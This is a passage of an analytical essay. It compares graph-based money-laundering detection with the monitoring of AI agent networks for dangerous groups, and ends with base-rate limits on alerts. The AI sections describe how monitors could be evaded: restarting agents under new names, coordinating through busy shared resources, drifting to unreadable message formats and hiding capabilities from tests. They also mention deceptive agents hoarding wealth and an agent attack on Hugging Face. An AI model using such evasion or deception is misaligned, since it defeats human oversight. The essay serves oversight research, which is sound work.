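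Ye and colleagues instead describe a pattern as a series of stages, for example "find the accounts that A pays, then the accounts that those pay", with loose conditions on the timing. Their program counts how many patterns each payment belongs to, and a classifier weighs these counts together with the amount, currency and other details. The classifier is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

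Deprez and colleagues designed a simpler score, between −1 and 1, for how closely an account's surroundings resemble a scatter-gather. To score A, the program finds the accounts that A deals with directly (the five mules) and those two steps away (only E). It calculates what share of the possible links between the mules and E exist, then subtracts the share that exist among the mules themselves. All five mules pay E and none pays another, so A scores 1. If one mule kept the money instead of paying E, four of the five links would exist and A would score 0.8. If instead all five paid E but two mules also paid each other, one of the ten possible links among the mules would exist and A would score 0.9.

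The company with five employees would score lower, because its employees also pay landlords and shops that they don't share. But a mule's other purchases lower A's score in the same way. Deprez and colleagues planted smurfing schemes in random networks and looked at the ten accounts with the highest scores. When a scheme had no links to the rest of the network, 33% of those accounts belonged to it. When existing accounts with other transactions served as mules, only 3% did. A decision tree that also used the scores of neighbouring accounts raised these figures to 78% and 34%.

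### Communities and flows

Community detection, which doesn't need a template, divides the graph into groups so that many more payments fall inside groups than one would expect if the same accounts had paid each other at random. The widely used Louvain method starts with every account in its own group, moves each account to the neighbouring group that most improves the division, then treats each group as a single node and repeats.

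The result depends on how strongly each payment links two accounts. In *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, Tariq and Hassani (2026) weight each payment by adding its share of everything the sender paid out to its share of everything the recipient took in. If A pays out $45,000 in total and a mule receives only $9,000, all of it from A, that payment has a weight of 9,000/45,000 + 9,000/9,000 = 1.2. The same $9,000 paid to a car dealer with receipts of $9 million would have a weight of only 0.201. This makes it harder for launderers to hide their connection by routing money through a busy account, because that account's other transactions shrink only one of the two shares in each payment's weight. Tariq and Hassani also build a small community around each account by following random paths from it, because a mule may work for several networks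 and the standard method puts each account in only one group.

Searching only within communities can reveal laundering, but it can also miss laundering that crosses between them. When Deprez and colleagues used the Louvain method to split a simulated payment network into manageable communities, 33% of the laundering links ran between communities and were lost, compared with 23% of all links. Scatter-gather patterns lost only 4% of their links, while gather-scatter patterns lost 57%.

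Other methods look for dense flows, meaning sets of accounts where a lot of money passes through and little stays. FlowScope, which Deprez and colleagues used for comparison, searches for intermediaries that send on nearly everything they receive. Tariq and Hassani follow the money from each account for up to five steps. At each step, their program traces no more than the amount that arrived, so if a mule receives $9,000 from A and then pays someone $20,000, at most $9,000 of that can count as A's money. The traces show whether each account mainly starts flows, passes them on or ends them, and this information goes to a classifier, as the pattern counts do.

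### What a graph neural network learns

A graph neural network learns from examples which surroundings are suspicious, so nobody has to specify a pattern. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as how many payments it made and their average size. In each round, the network combines the lists of an account's neighbours, for instance by averaging them, and uses the result to update the account's own list. After one round, E's list reflects that five accounts each paid it $8,800. After two, it also reflects that each of those accounts had received $9,000 from an account that pays out many such sums. A final step turns the lists into probabilities of laundering. During training, a program adjusts the weights used in these calculations until the probabilities fit the known cases as well as possible.

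Some accounts have thousands of neighbours, so the network often uses only a sample of them. *Amatriciana* (Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector based on GraphSAGE, a design that samples neighbours and then combines their lists. The detector also groups payments by hour and processes them in order, because a plain average would discard the sequence.

The basic design can miss signs of laundering. If information travels only in the direction of the payments, E's list reflects what A did, but A's list never reflects where the money went. E's list would also look much the same if five similar accounts had funded the five mules, which is far less suspicious. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) lets information travel both ways, updates a list for each payment as well as each account, and numbers the payments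 at each account so that the network can tell them apart.

### Classifying whole subgraphs

Most of these methods classify a single payment or account, but launderers move money through groups of accounts. In *The Shape of Money Laundering*, Bellei, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether a program could classify a whole subgraph. Their dataset, Elliptic2, covers a year of Bitcoin payments. Each of its 49 million nodes is a set of addresses that probably have the same owner, and 196 million edges connect them. They labelled 121,810 small subgraphs, of which 2,763 (2.3%) were suspicious.

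The labels come from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency and knows who owns some of the nodes. A path of up to six steps is labeled suspicious if it leads from a known illicit owner, such as a scam or a dark market, to a legitimate service, such as an exchange, with no apparent change of ownership on the way. A path between two legitimate owners is labeled licit. The program has to classify the paths without access to the owners' labels.

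Bellei and colleagues tried three methods, none of which used amounts or dates. Two used only information from inside each subgraph and did little better than chance. The third, a graph neural network called GLASS, also used the surrounding graph. In a test on 12,181 subgraphs, it flagged 245 of the 291 suspicious ones (84%). It also flagged 765 legitimate ones, so about 76% of its alerts were false.

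Song, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Money Laundering Subgraphs on the Blockchain*, investigated why the inside of a subgraph is so little help in detecting laundering. They counted the arrangements of two, three and four connected nodes in laundering and legitimate subgraphs and found that the counts were rather similar. They then described each subgraph only by the accounts that sent money into it and received money from it, and got better results than GLASS. The improvement partly follows from the labelling rule, which itself depends on who is at each end. But the findings also suggest that launderers and honest users move money in much the same patterns, at least over a few steps.

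Bellei and colleagues also tested GLASS on subgraphs without labels. They gave a cryptocurrency exchange 52 deposits from subgraphs the model classified as suspicious, and the exchange checked the recipients against its customer records. It found 14 accounts with possible links to illicit activity, including 8 with definite links to money laundering or fraud. Among all the exchange's customers, fewer than 0.1% are associated with laundering or fraud. The paper compares that rate with all 14 accounts (27%), but the 8 (15%) are the fairer comparison because the rate covers only laundering and fraud. On that comparison, the flagged accounts were at least 150 times as likely as the average customer to have such a link. This is probably the best evidence that graph analysis can find laundering its users didn't already know about, though the sample was small and all the deposits went to one exchange.

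The Elliptic2 tests used subgraphs that had already been cut out, but an investigator has to find them, and a graph with *n* nodes has 2^*n* possible subsets, far too many to check. Song and colleagues propose a search that starts with a list of possible senders and a list of possible receivers, which someone still has to supply. The search splits each list in half and scores the four pairings. It keeps the most suspicious pairings and splits them again, until each contains one sender and one receiver. With 1,024 of each, this takes ten rounds, whereas checking every pair separately would take more than a million tests.

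### Why accuracy misleads

When almost every case is harmless, accuracy mostly measures how rarely a program raises an alert. Sub2Vec, one of the two methods that failed on Elliptic2, classified 94.4% of the test subgraphs correctly, slightly more than the 93.3% for GLASS. A program that called every subgraph licit would have scored 97.6% and found no laundering.

Better scores measure performance on the rare cases. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, so it is 100% minus the false-alarm share. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. It is low if either is low, but it also depends on where the analyst sets the threshold for an alert. Some papers also report a version of F1 averaged over all cases, which in a two-way classification equals accuracy. The figures of 94.4% and 93.3% above are scores of this kind.

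Average precision needs no threshold. The program ranks all cases from most to least suspicious, and the score averages the precision at each point in the list where a case of actual laundering appears. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the base rate, so 0.2 is poor if a fifth of the cases are laundering but very good if one in a thousand is.

Another common score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen real case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A random ranking scores 0.5. A ranking with a high AUC can still be useless to an investigator. On a simulated network of two million accounts, the scatter-gather score of Deprez and colleagues had an AUC of 0.91 for the accounts most heavily involved in laundering, so each of these had, on average, nearly 180,000 harmless accounts ranked above it. None of them was among the thousand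 highest-scoring accounts, though there were very few to find.

### Benchmark results

Banks rarely share transaction data, so most research uses simulated payments. The main source is AMLworld, from Altman and colleagues at IBM. It simulates people, companies and banks that pay wages, buy supplies and draw pensions, along with criminals who launder money from activities such as smuggling and extortion. The simulator tracks where all the money came from, so every laundering payment is labelled correctly. Its datasets range from 5 million to 180 million payments, of which between about 1 in 800 and 1 in 2,000 are laundering.

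Altman and colleagues reached an F1 score of 63% on the smallest set with a higher laundering rate, using gradient-boosted trees that used pattern counts. Their best graph neural network scored 57% on the same set. The trees scored 24% on the largest set with a lower rate. Di Gennaro and colleagues report 76% on data from the same simulator, but for classifying accounts rather than payments.

The table gives average precision for four datasets. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the programs classify different things.

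| Dataset | Data | Cases to classify | Illicit share | Average precision | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| AMLworld (small, higher rate) | Simulated | 4.5 million payments | 0.12% | 0.65 | Shahbazi and colleagues |
| TransXion | Simulated | 3.0 million payments | 0.15% | 0.37 | Chen and colleagues |
| Elliptic2 | Real (Bitcoin) | 121,810 subgraphs | 2.3% | 0.21 | Bellei and colleagues |
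| HOFINET | Real (interbank) | 758,994 accounts per period | 1.3% (test period) | 0.67 | Lim and colleagues |

These scores are all far above chance, but it is less clear how much of that comes from the network. Shahbazi and colleagues gave gradient-boosted trees the same input features as their graph neural network, and the trees' average precision was only 0.38. A graph neural network of similar size without their improvements scored 0.34. They conclude that the improvements matter more than size, which is plausible, although they also trained the improved network with a different objective. Deprez and colleagues used GraphSAGE to rank accounts in the same simulated data. When it used only the structure of the graph, 40 of the thousand highest-ranked accounts were launderers. That rose to 717 when they added the amounts, currencies and number of banks involved. Structure therefore seems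 to help a good deal in combination with other information, but rather little by itself.

The evidence from a real payment system is less favourable to graph methods. *TRACK*, a 2027 conference paper by Lim, Tae and colleagues, tested many detectors on five datasets, including HOFINET, a private record of real payments between banks. The paper's own method examines each of an account's payments separately, with some facts about the other party's history, and keeps the strongest signals, so that a few suspicious payments don't disappear in an average of hundreds. This method, which doesn't pass information around the graph, had the highest average precision on HOFINET, at 0.67. Gradient-boosted trees given only summary statistics for each account came second with 0.65, ahead of every graph neural network in the comparison.

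The top of the list matters most to an investigator with limited time. About 95 of the first 100 accounts that Lim and colleagues' method flagged on HOFINET had a payment already marked as suspicious, as did about 740 of the first 1,000. But those 1,000 alerts covered only 27% of the accounts with such payments.

### Planted patterns and incomplete labels

A detector tested on simulated data may have learned only how the simulator works. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TransXion* that most simulators insert copies of a few fixed templates, which makes detection look easier than it is. Five graph neural networks each had an average precision of at least 0.97 on SAML-D, an older simulated dataset. On the researchers' own TransXion data, published in April 2026, the same designs scored between 0.27 and 0.35, though their AUC stayed at 0.95 or above. Adding customer profiles, with details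 such as a person's usual activity, raised the best average precision to 0.37.

To make TransXion, Chen and colleagues had a program alter laundering schemes by adding intermediaries, splitting and merging accounts, and changing amounts and dates. They rewarded the program when a detector did worse. Detectors therefore score low on TransXion partly because it was designed to be hard for them, and nobody knows whether real launderers are as hard to find. But when Chen and colleagues altered the laundering schemes in AMLworld the same way and left the legitimate payments unchanged, one detector's average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Part of the original score apparently depended on details that a launderer could change.

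Detectors can also fail when only the dataset changes. Altman and colleagues trained models on AMLworld data with more laundering and tested them on data from the same simulator with less. Their F1 scores on the small test set were essentially zero until the researchers retrained them, although on the medium-sized set the models did better than those trained on that set.

Criminals in AMLworld also launder money outside the templates, by paying employees and buying supplies. According to Deprez and colleagues' counts, 38% of laundering payments in the small dataset with a higher laundering rate, and 81% in the large dataset with a lower one, belong to none of the eight patterns. A program that searched perfectly for all eight would miss these payments. Simulators can also be unrealistic in more basic ways. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on simulated laundering data, notes that an earlier simulator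 let no money enter or leave the network.

Real data avoid this problem but have worse labels. Altman and colleagues point out that credit card companies learn about most fraud because customers complain about purchases they didn't make. Laundering leaves no such charge for customers to complain about. A bank's records show which accounts its investigators suspected, and they mostly looked at accounts that existing rules had flagged. Launderers who went unnoticed appear in the data as honest customers.

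This distorts both training and testing. A model trained on such records learns to reproduce past suspicions, and if it finds a launderer whom investigators missed, the test counts this as a false alarm. Some of the other 38 accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange may have been such cases. The flags in HOFINET are also limited because Lim and colleagues count both parties to a flagged payment, including any who did nothing wrong. High scores on these data show that a program can cheaply reproduce existing judgments, which is useful to a bank, but they don't show what share of all laundering it would find.

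### What the methods need

The financial evidence supports premise 2 under fairly specific conditions. The first is that someone knows roughly what to look for. Scatter-gather searches work because investigators had already seen money move that way. Community detection can find unfamiliar groups, but most communities are families, firms and their customers, so an analyst needs another reason to suspect one.

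Methods that learn from examples also need labels, though the labels can be incomplete. When Deprez and colleagues labelled an account as laundering only if almost all its payments were laundering, the large simulated dataset had so few positive cases that their trained trees ranked accounts worse than the scatter-gather score, which needs no training. Elliptic2 was possible because a company had spent years working out who owned certain Bitcoin addresses.

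The methods that follow flows depend on money being conserved. A mule who has received $9,000 either still has it or has sent it somewhere, and can't send the same $9,000 to two people. An analyst can therefore compare what enters an account with what leaves it, and put an upper limit on how much of E's money came from A. Fees, delays and honest income blur the comparison, and cash withdrawals make the money hard to follow. But if money weren't conserved, the graph would show only that A and E had both dealt with the mules, and the company with five employees would look much more like the fraudster.

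## Whether a dangerous group of agents leaves a recognisable pattern

Methods for finding launderers depend on known patterns, past cases and the conservation of money. An overseer of AI agents has much less of all three. For agents, the case for premise 2 rests on a few proposed signals, some statistical measures that researchers have tried on small or simulated groups, and one recent theory.

### The proposed signals

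Tomašev and colleagues describe four main signs that a network may be becoming more capable than its members, but harmless activity can also produce all of them.

| Signal | What the overseer must record | Harmless activity that also produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A subgroup that stays together and exchanges a lot of data | Messages, delegations and payments over time, with lasting identities | One firm's agents doing its daily work |
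| Resources building up in one group | Balances, computer rentals and the owner of each agent | A popular service, or a platform that holds money for its users |
| A sudden jump in the group's success rate | Results on comparable tasks before and after | A model upgrade, a better tool or easier jobs |
| A rise in the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups complete | Results, a difficulty score for each task, and what single agents can do | General progress in models |

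They also suggest faster warning signs that could trigger automatic brakes on the market, such as a burst of transactions or one agent creating many others. But harmless agents could set these off too, since a travel company's agents might well do both on the first day of a sale.

The interaction network shows the subgroups and some of the resources. Detecting the other two signals requires records of results, which a network of messages or payments doesn't contain. A payment record shows that one agent paid another for work, but not how hard the work was or whether it succeeded.

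The difficulty signal also needs a comparison with single agents. Suppose the best single agents can complete 40-hour tasks and the best groups can complete 60-hour tasks. If better models later raise these figures to 80 and 120 hours, groups can complete tasks twice as long as before, but still only 1.5 times as long as single agents can. That ratio is a better measure of what coordination adds than the groups' task length alone.

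A little evidence suggests that unusual wealth can indicate bad behaviour. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest agents. Ruan reports this result second-hand and works for a blockchain foundation that is developing its own system for governing agents. The result also concerns deceptive agents, but a group can gain a dangerous capability without deceiving anyone.

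Tomašev and colleagues would worry most when several signals appear together. This should remove some false alarms, but the signals also tend to appear together in a successful business. A start-up with a better orchestrator may complete more jobs, take on harder ones, earn more money and keep the same agents working closely together, so an overseer who waited for all four signals could still flag it.

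### Density and persistence

The simplest way to look for a stable subgroup is to measure how densely its members are connected and how long they stay together. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if 36 of those pairs exchange messages, the group's density is 0.8. Persistence is the overlap in the group's membership between two dates. If eight of the ten agents remain a week later and two others have joined, 8 of the 12 agents involved were members on both dates, an overlap of 0.67.

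A group with a density of 80% would stand out in a large network like the Moltbook network described earlier, which had a density of roughly 0.05%. But ten agents that run a company's payroll could easily reach 80% too. Density can help an overseer find organised groups, but most of them will be organised for ordinary reasons.

Measuring persistence is a problem with agents in a way it isn't with bank accounts, because an operator can delete its agents every night and start identical ones every morning under new names. The measured overlap is then zero, even though the same group is effectively still at work. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track what agents can do and how their skills fit together, as well as who they are. An overseer could compare roles instead of names, for example by checking whether each day's network contains a planner, a programmer and a tester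 with the same owner. This would catch the restarted group but also match thousands of ordinary software teams.

A group can also be absent from the graph altogether, like the agents in Riedl's guessing game, which coordinated without exchanging messages.

### What deployed agents' networks look like

Studies of Moltbook suggest that it is much less active than its headline numbers imply. Ruan cites a count of more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 were active during a three-week study. The agents belong to far fewer people. In the network described earlier, each agent was linked to about nine others on average. These links are weak evidence of cooperation, because an agent can comment on a post without working with its author. A cluster on Moltbook may therefore only be a set of agents that discuss the same topic.

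Other cases are better examples of cooperation. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a project by Sage in which agents have shared an environment with lasting memory for over a year. When asked to deal with agents outside the village, they built a public code repository as a contact point, wrote files that other agents could read automatically, and changed their conventions when exchanges went badly. They also listed themselves in public directories of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise found each other through a message board.

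In both cases, agents used a shared place to coordinate, and a graph of direct messages would miss much of that coordination. An overseer could add repositories, message boards and tools to the graph as nodes. Agents also seem to be building more of these shared resources themselves. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on Model Context Protocol servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

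But adding shared resources creates the opposite problem. If 5,000 agents use the same public repository, it connects about 12.5 million pairs of agents, and in nearly all of those pairs the two agents have nothing to do with each other. The overseer would have to give popular resources little weight, so a group could avoid notice by coordinating through one.

### Detecting changes in behaviour

A monitor can also question the agents and check whether their answers change. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) presents a method that does this without access to the interaction graph or any agent's internals. Tomašev and colleagues cite it as a way to detect abrupt changes.

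The monitor asks every agent the same questions on two dates, repeating each question several times because a model's answers vary. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages each agent's lists for each question. It then places all the agents on a map with a few dimensions, so that agents with similar answers are close together. An agent whose answers change between the two dates moves on this map. To judge whether the move could be chance, the program shuffles the agent's answers between the dates many times and checks how often the shuffled answers produce a move at least as large.

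Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each was a small language model with access to one politician's tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, each agent answered 100 questions each on public health, general politics and sweets, and answered every question 25 times. Generating the answers, about 10.4 million in total, took roughly 126 hours on one high-end chip. The largest shifts on public health clustered in the two years after Covid began. The pattern for politics was weaker and could have been chance, and there was none for sweets.

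The method therefore detected a real change that nobody had programmed into the agents. But the monitor had to ask about the right subject, since questions only about sweets would have missed the effect of the pandemic. The agents also changed somewhat on all three subjects, so change alone is a weak reason for suspicion. In separate simulations, the test flagged 5 to 10% of agents that had not changed, although it was designed to flag 5%. A variant that uses the answers more cautiously brings the rate close to 5% but misses slightly more real changes.

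Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that their method can't identify the cause of a change. It also can't yet distinguish harmless drift from drift towards something dangerous, and it would need an initial period to establish how much agents with memory normally change.

A more basic limitation for detecting dangerous groups is that every agent answers alone. Bridgeford and Helm's test for groups uses fewer resources and kept false positives close to 5% in most of their simulations, but it still compares the members' separate answers at two dates. If the same agents became more capable as a group because someone found a better way to divide their work, their separate answers might not change.

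### Measuring synergy

Riedl's measures look for something that belongs to the group. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of measure for testing whether a group is really more than the sum of its members. One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's current state predicts its next state better than the members do separately:

*S* = *I*(group now; group next) − the sum over all agents of *I*(agent now; group next)

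Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the guessing game, the group's state is how far its total is from the target. Suppose the current state gives 1 bit of information about the next one, and each of ten agents alone gives 0.05 bits. Then *S* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a positive value indicates synergy. But if each agent gives 0.2 bits because the agents behave alike, *S* is 1 − 2 = −1. The subtraction counts their shared information ten times, so the test can miss synergy in a group whose members also behave alike.

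This test was not sensitive enough to judge single groups, as an overseer must. Riedl ran it on 600 groups, and only about 3.5% of them individually passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. Taken together, the 600 results were highly significant, so at least some of the groups had synergy.

Another of Riedl's measures is how well three agents together predict the group's next state. By this measure, many more groups showed significant coordination when the agents had been told to think about what the others might do. In those groups, three agents predicted little more than the best two of them did. Riedl attributes this to the agents responding to the same public feedback instead of to each other. Trading agents that follow the same market price might show a similar pattern, even if they had never dealt with one another.

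The guessing game is also unusually easy to measure. Every agent produces one number per round, the rounds are short, and the group's error is known. With deployed agents, an overseer would have to decide what the "state" of a group is when one member writes code and another reads company filings. Synergy is not the same as capability, since it didn't predict success in the game by itself. In preliminary runs, each extra agent reduced a group's odds of success by about 8%.

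### Better coordination between unchanged agents

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, the theoretical paper in which a platform can tip its agents into coordinated work, gives a formula for when this happens. Agents in its model have a visible track record, which affects the role each one takes when it meets another. If taking a role strengthens the record enough, small differences between agents grow into stable roles. The condition is that a quantity called the loop gain exceeds 1. For a single convention about who does what, the gain is

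Λ = (2β/γ) × η × (1 − ρ)/σ × *u*

The first factor measures how lasting the records are. In it, β is how strongly actions affect an agent's record, and γ is how quickly the record fades. Of the other terms, η is how well agents interpret what they see, σ is the noise in the signal, and *u* is the strength of the convention. The correlation ρ describes how the platform matches agents. It is 0 if the platform pairs agents at random, close to 1 if it pairs similar agents, and close to −1 if it pairs agents from opposite ends of the ranking.

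Suppose the gain is 0.6 with random partners. If the platform starts to pair opposites, (1 − ρ) rises from 1 to almost 2 and the gain rises to almost 1.2. Stable roles now form, although no agent's ability has changed. Halving the noise in the signal would have the same effect.

The theory also suggests an early warning. Below the threshold, the variation between agents' records is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), where Λ is the gain, so it is twice its minimum at a gain of 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and twenty times at 0.95. In principle, a monitor could sample many agents' records at one moment and estimate how close the population is to forming roles.

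With many conventions, roles can appear one after another or all at once. The paper compares two populations that both form one kind of role at a gain of 1 and then seem to settle. In one, all the remaining roles appear together at a gain of 13, and in the other at 104. A monitor that counted roles as they formed could not tell the populations apart before the remaining roles appeared. A monitor could distinguish them if it had measured the variation between records at a gain of 0.95, but the difference is only about 7%, so detecting it would require a large sample of agents. The forecast would also become outdated as the conventions changed.

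This is the most specific account so far of what a monitor should measure and why it might work. It has not been tested on deployed agents, and only the platform, or someone with the platform's access, would have the track records. It predicts specialisation, which is as useful to an accounts department as to a fraud ring. An overseer who received the warning would know that a population was about to become organised, but would still have to find out what it was organised to do.

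### Finding a bad member of a team

Researchers have had more success with a different problem, finding a malicious or compromised agent inside a team. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which a single persuasive adversary reduced a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network to find agents that are under attack. After each round of conversation, it builds a graph in which each node represents what an agent has said and each edge represents the messages that agent has sent to another. The neural network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The program then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents, so they can still receive messages but can't influence the others.

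Wang and colleagues trained the network on simulated teams in which they knew which agents were attackers. Some attackers had instructions to spread wrong answers to exam questions, some had false information in their memory, and others abused tools. The teams ranged from sparsely connected, with a fifth of the possible communication links, to fully connected. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions. The attack success rate rose from 29% at the start to 46% after three rounds without the defence, but was 27.5% after three rounds with it. Across the tests, the defence reduced the rate by about 21 to 22 percentage points for planted instructions, 16 for false memories and 13 for tool attacks. It hardly helped GPT-4o agents in a chain on school mathematics, where the attack had barely worked.

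These results show that a program can learn to find trouble in a communication graph when it has labelled examples and can read the messages, but not that it could find a dangerous group. An attacker stands out because it behaves differently from its teammates, while the members of a dangerous group may all be doing their jobs well. The attacks also made teams worse at their tasks, whereas a dangerous group has become better at something. A detector trained on sabotaged teams might well classify a skilled and cooperative group of hackers as healthy.

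The remedy also differs. An overseer can cut off a saboteur and let the rest of the team continue. But when the danger comes from how a group's members combine, there may be no saboteur, and the overseer would have to choose which useful agent or link to remove.

### Where the comparison with money fails

The most important difference between capability and money is that capability is not conserved. Unlike a money mule who has passed money on, an agent that teaches another to find software flaws keeps the skill and can teach a thousand more. Because an agent can pass on capability without limit, methods that follow flows of money have no direct equivalent for skills.

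The size of an interaction between agents is also a poor guide to its importance. A $9,000 payment usually matters more to an investigator than a $9 one, but a twelve-character password sent between agents may matter more than a thousand pages of text. A group may also acquire a capability without any agent having sent it to another, because some capabilities exist only in combination, as Spera's hypergraph result shows.

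Some of what agents need is conserved, though, because two agents can't spend the same dollar or use the same hour of a rented chip. An overseer could therefore apply flow methods to money and computing power to look for groups gathering more than their declared work requires. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that agents with the strongest models have to send each step of their reasoning through a few cloud providers, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to detect agents outside human control. Monitoring this traffic works less well for models that run on their owners' machines, and it measures how much an agent is thinking but not what it is thinking about.

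Another problem is the lack of known cases, whereas laundering researchers have some labelled ones, even if the labels are imperfect. Bollinger and colleagues drew on 14 expert interviews to compile 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The experts favoured signs such as an agent doing far more than its task requires, or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed scored low because it is easy to imitate. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had been able to validate such methods, because no real incidents had been confirmed.

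The Hugging Face attack is probably the closest thing to a confirmed case of a dangerous group, and its records should be very useful to researchers. But a detector trained on one incident would mostly learn the details of that incident. Researchers can simulate more examples, as Wang and colleagues did, though a detector trained on these may only learn to recognise the simulator. This has already happened with simulated laundering data.

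Finally, harmless and dangerous work can produce the same graph. Suppose a planner sends work to a researcher, a programmer and a tester, and a fifth agent assembles the results. They could be writing a tax program or malicious software, with the same number of messages at the same times, and the only difference may be in what the messages mean. The problem is milder in money laundering, where honest and criminal payments also form similar patterns but an investigator can often check where the money came from.

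Reading the agents' messages, as G-Safeguard does, would probably help an overseer more than any refinement of the graph, as long as the messages stay readable. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language towards compressed formats that people can't interpret, simply because these are more efficient. They suggest requiring agents to attach a readable explanation to each hand-off, but note that the explanation might not match the agent's real reasoning.

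### Using the graph to decide what to test

Supporters of network monitoring can reasonably reply to many of these objections that graph signals don't have to prove a group is dangerous if an overseer can use them to choose groups for direct testing. The cryptocurrency exchange in Bellei and colleagues' study similarly used a model's flags to decide which customer records to check.

This makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, because the pattern now only has to pick out groups that are dangerous considerably more often than average, rather than separate dangerous groups from harmless ones. Density, growing resources and a widening lead over single agents could plausibly pick out such groups when combined, but nobody appears to have shown yet that they do.

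An overseer with enough access can also copy a group of agents and watch how the copy behaves, which a bank can't do with its customers. The copy would need each member's model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions, along with the rules for assigning work. Leaving out the orchestrator or the shared message board might remove what makes the group capable.

The copies would then attempt the dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, in a closed environment with simulated versions of the outside services they use. For hacking, this could be a simulated company network like the one the UK AI Security Institute uses to test single models. Each copy would also attempt the task alone with the whole group's budget. With ten agents and 20 runs of each arrangement, this would take 220 runs. Testing every subgroup would take 20,460, so the overseer would instead remove a few likely key members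 and check whether the group could still do the task.

If the members belong to different owners, an overseer may be unable to copy them all. It could instead offer harmless test jobs on the live market and record which groups complete them. Tomašev and colleagues list a sudden rise in success on benchmark tasks as one trigger for restricting a group. Live jobs would test the agents as they really work. However, a group could hire outsiders to help, and the overseer could hardly use a task that was itself dangerous.

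A positive result would be far stronger evidence than any pattern in a graph. A negative result would be weaker evidence because, as Reid and colleagues point out, one success is enough to show that a capability exists, but no practical number of failures can rule it out if the agents have a reason to hide it. Results also go out of date, because the tools and other agents around a group keep changing. An overseer would have to repeat the test whenever the group gained a new kind of member or a better way to divide its work, and would therefore need to keep watching the network even after a group had passed.

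## Base rates and the limits they set on detection

Graph signals can help an overseer decide which groups to test only if the alerts are right often enough, or easy enough to check, to be worth acting on. This is premise 3 of the feasibility claim. How often the alerts are right depends on the monitor's error rates and, more than most people expect, on how rare dangerous groups are.

### From error rates to the share of correct alerts

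Suppose a monitor examines *N* cases with a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*. There are *Nb* real cases, and the monitor flags *Nbd* of them. There are *N*(1 − *b*) harmless cases, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives

share of correct alerts = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, and the result is 100% minus the false-alarm share. The rule is often easier to use with odds. Before an alert, the odds that a case is real are *b* to 1 − *b*, and an alert multiplies them by *d*/*f*.

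People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore *b*, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

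Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that generates a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. A detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be right. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at that rate, the share would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit such a detector. He assumed the frequencies, but the conclusion holds for any sufficiently rare event. Of the detectors with published results at the time, the best came close to the required false-positive rate, and several had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

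### An example with 50,000 clusters

Suppose a network of AI agents contains 50,000 stable clusters, of which 5 are dangerous, the same base rate as in Axelsson's medical example. A monitor that detects 90% of dangerous clusters flags 4.5 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 49,995 harmless clusters, it produces about 500 false alerts, so under 1% of its alerts identify a dangerous cluster.

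| False-positive rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |

For half the alerts to be right, the monitor can make only 4.5 false alerts, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. At a 1% false-positive rate, perfect detection would raise the share of correct alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%. A monitor strict enough to make so few false alerts would also probably miss more of the dangerous clusters than the table assumes.

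Graph methods for finding laundering fall far short of this standard. GLASS, the network that Bellei and colleagues tested on Bitcoin subgraphs, had a false-positive rate of 6.4%. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) reports 6.8% for a graph method on 5 million simulated payments. Both rates are more than 700 times too high for the cluster example. Stricter thresholds would lower them, but the methods would then miss more laundering.

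About 24% of GLASS's alerts were correct, because suspicious subgraphs were relatively common in its test, at 2.4% of the total. If only 1 subgraph in 10,000 were suspicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alert in 765 would be correct.

### Adding a second test

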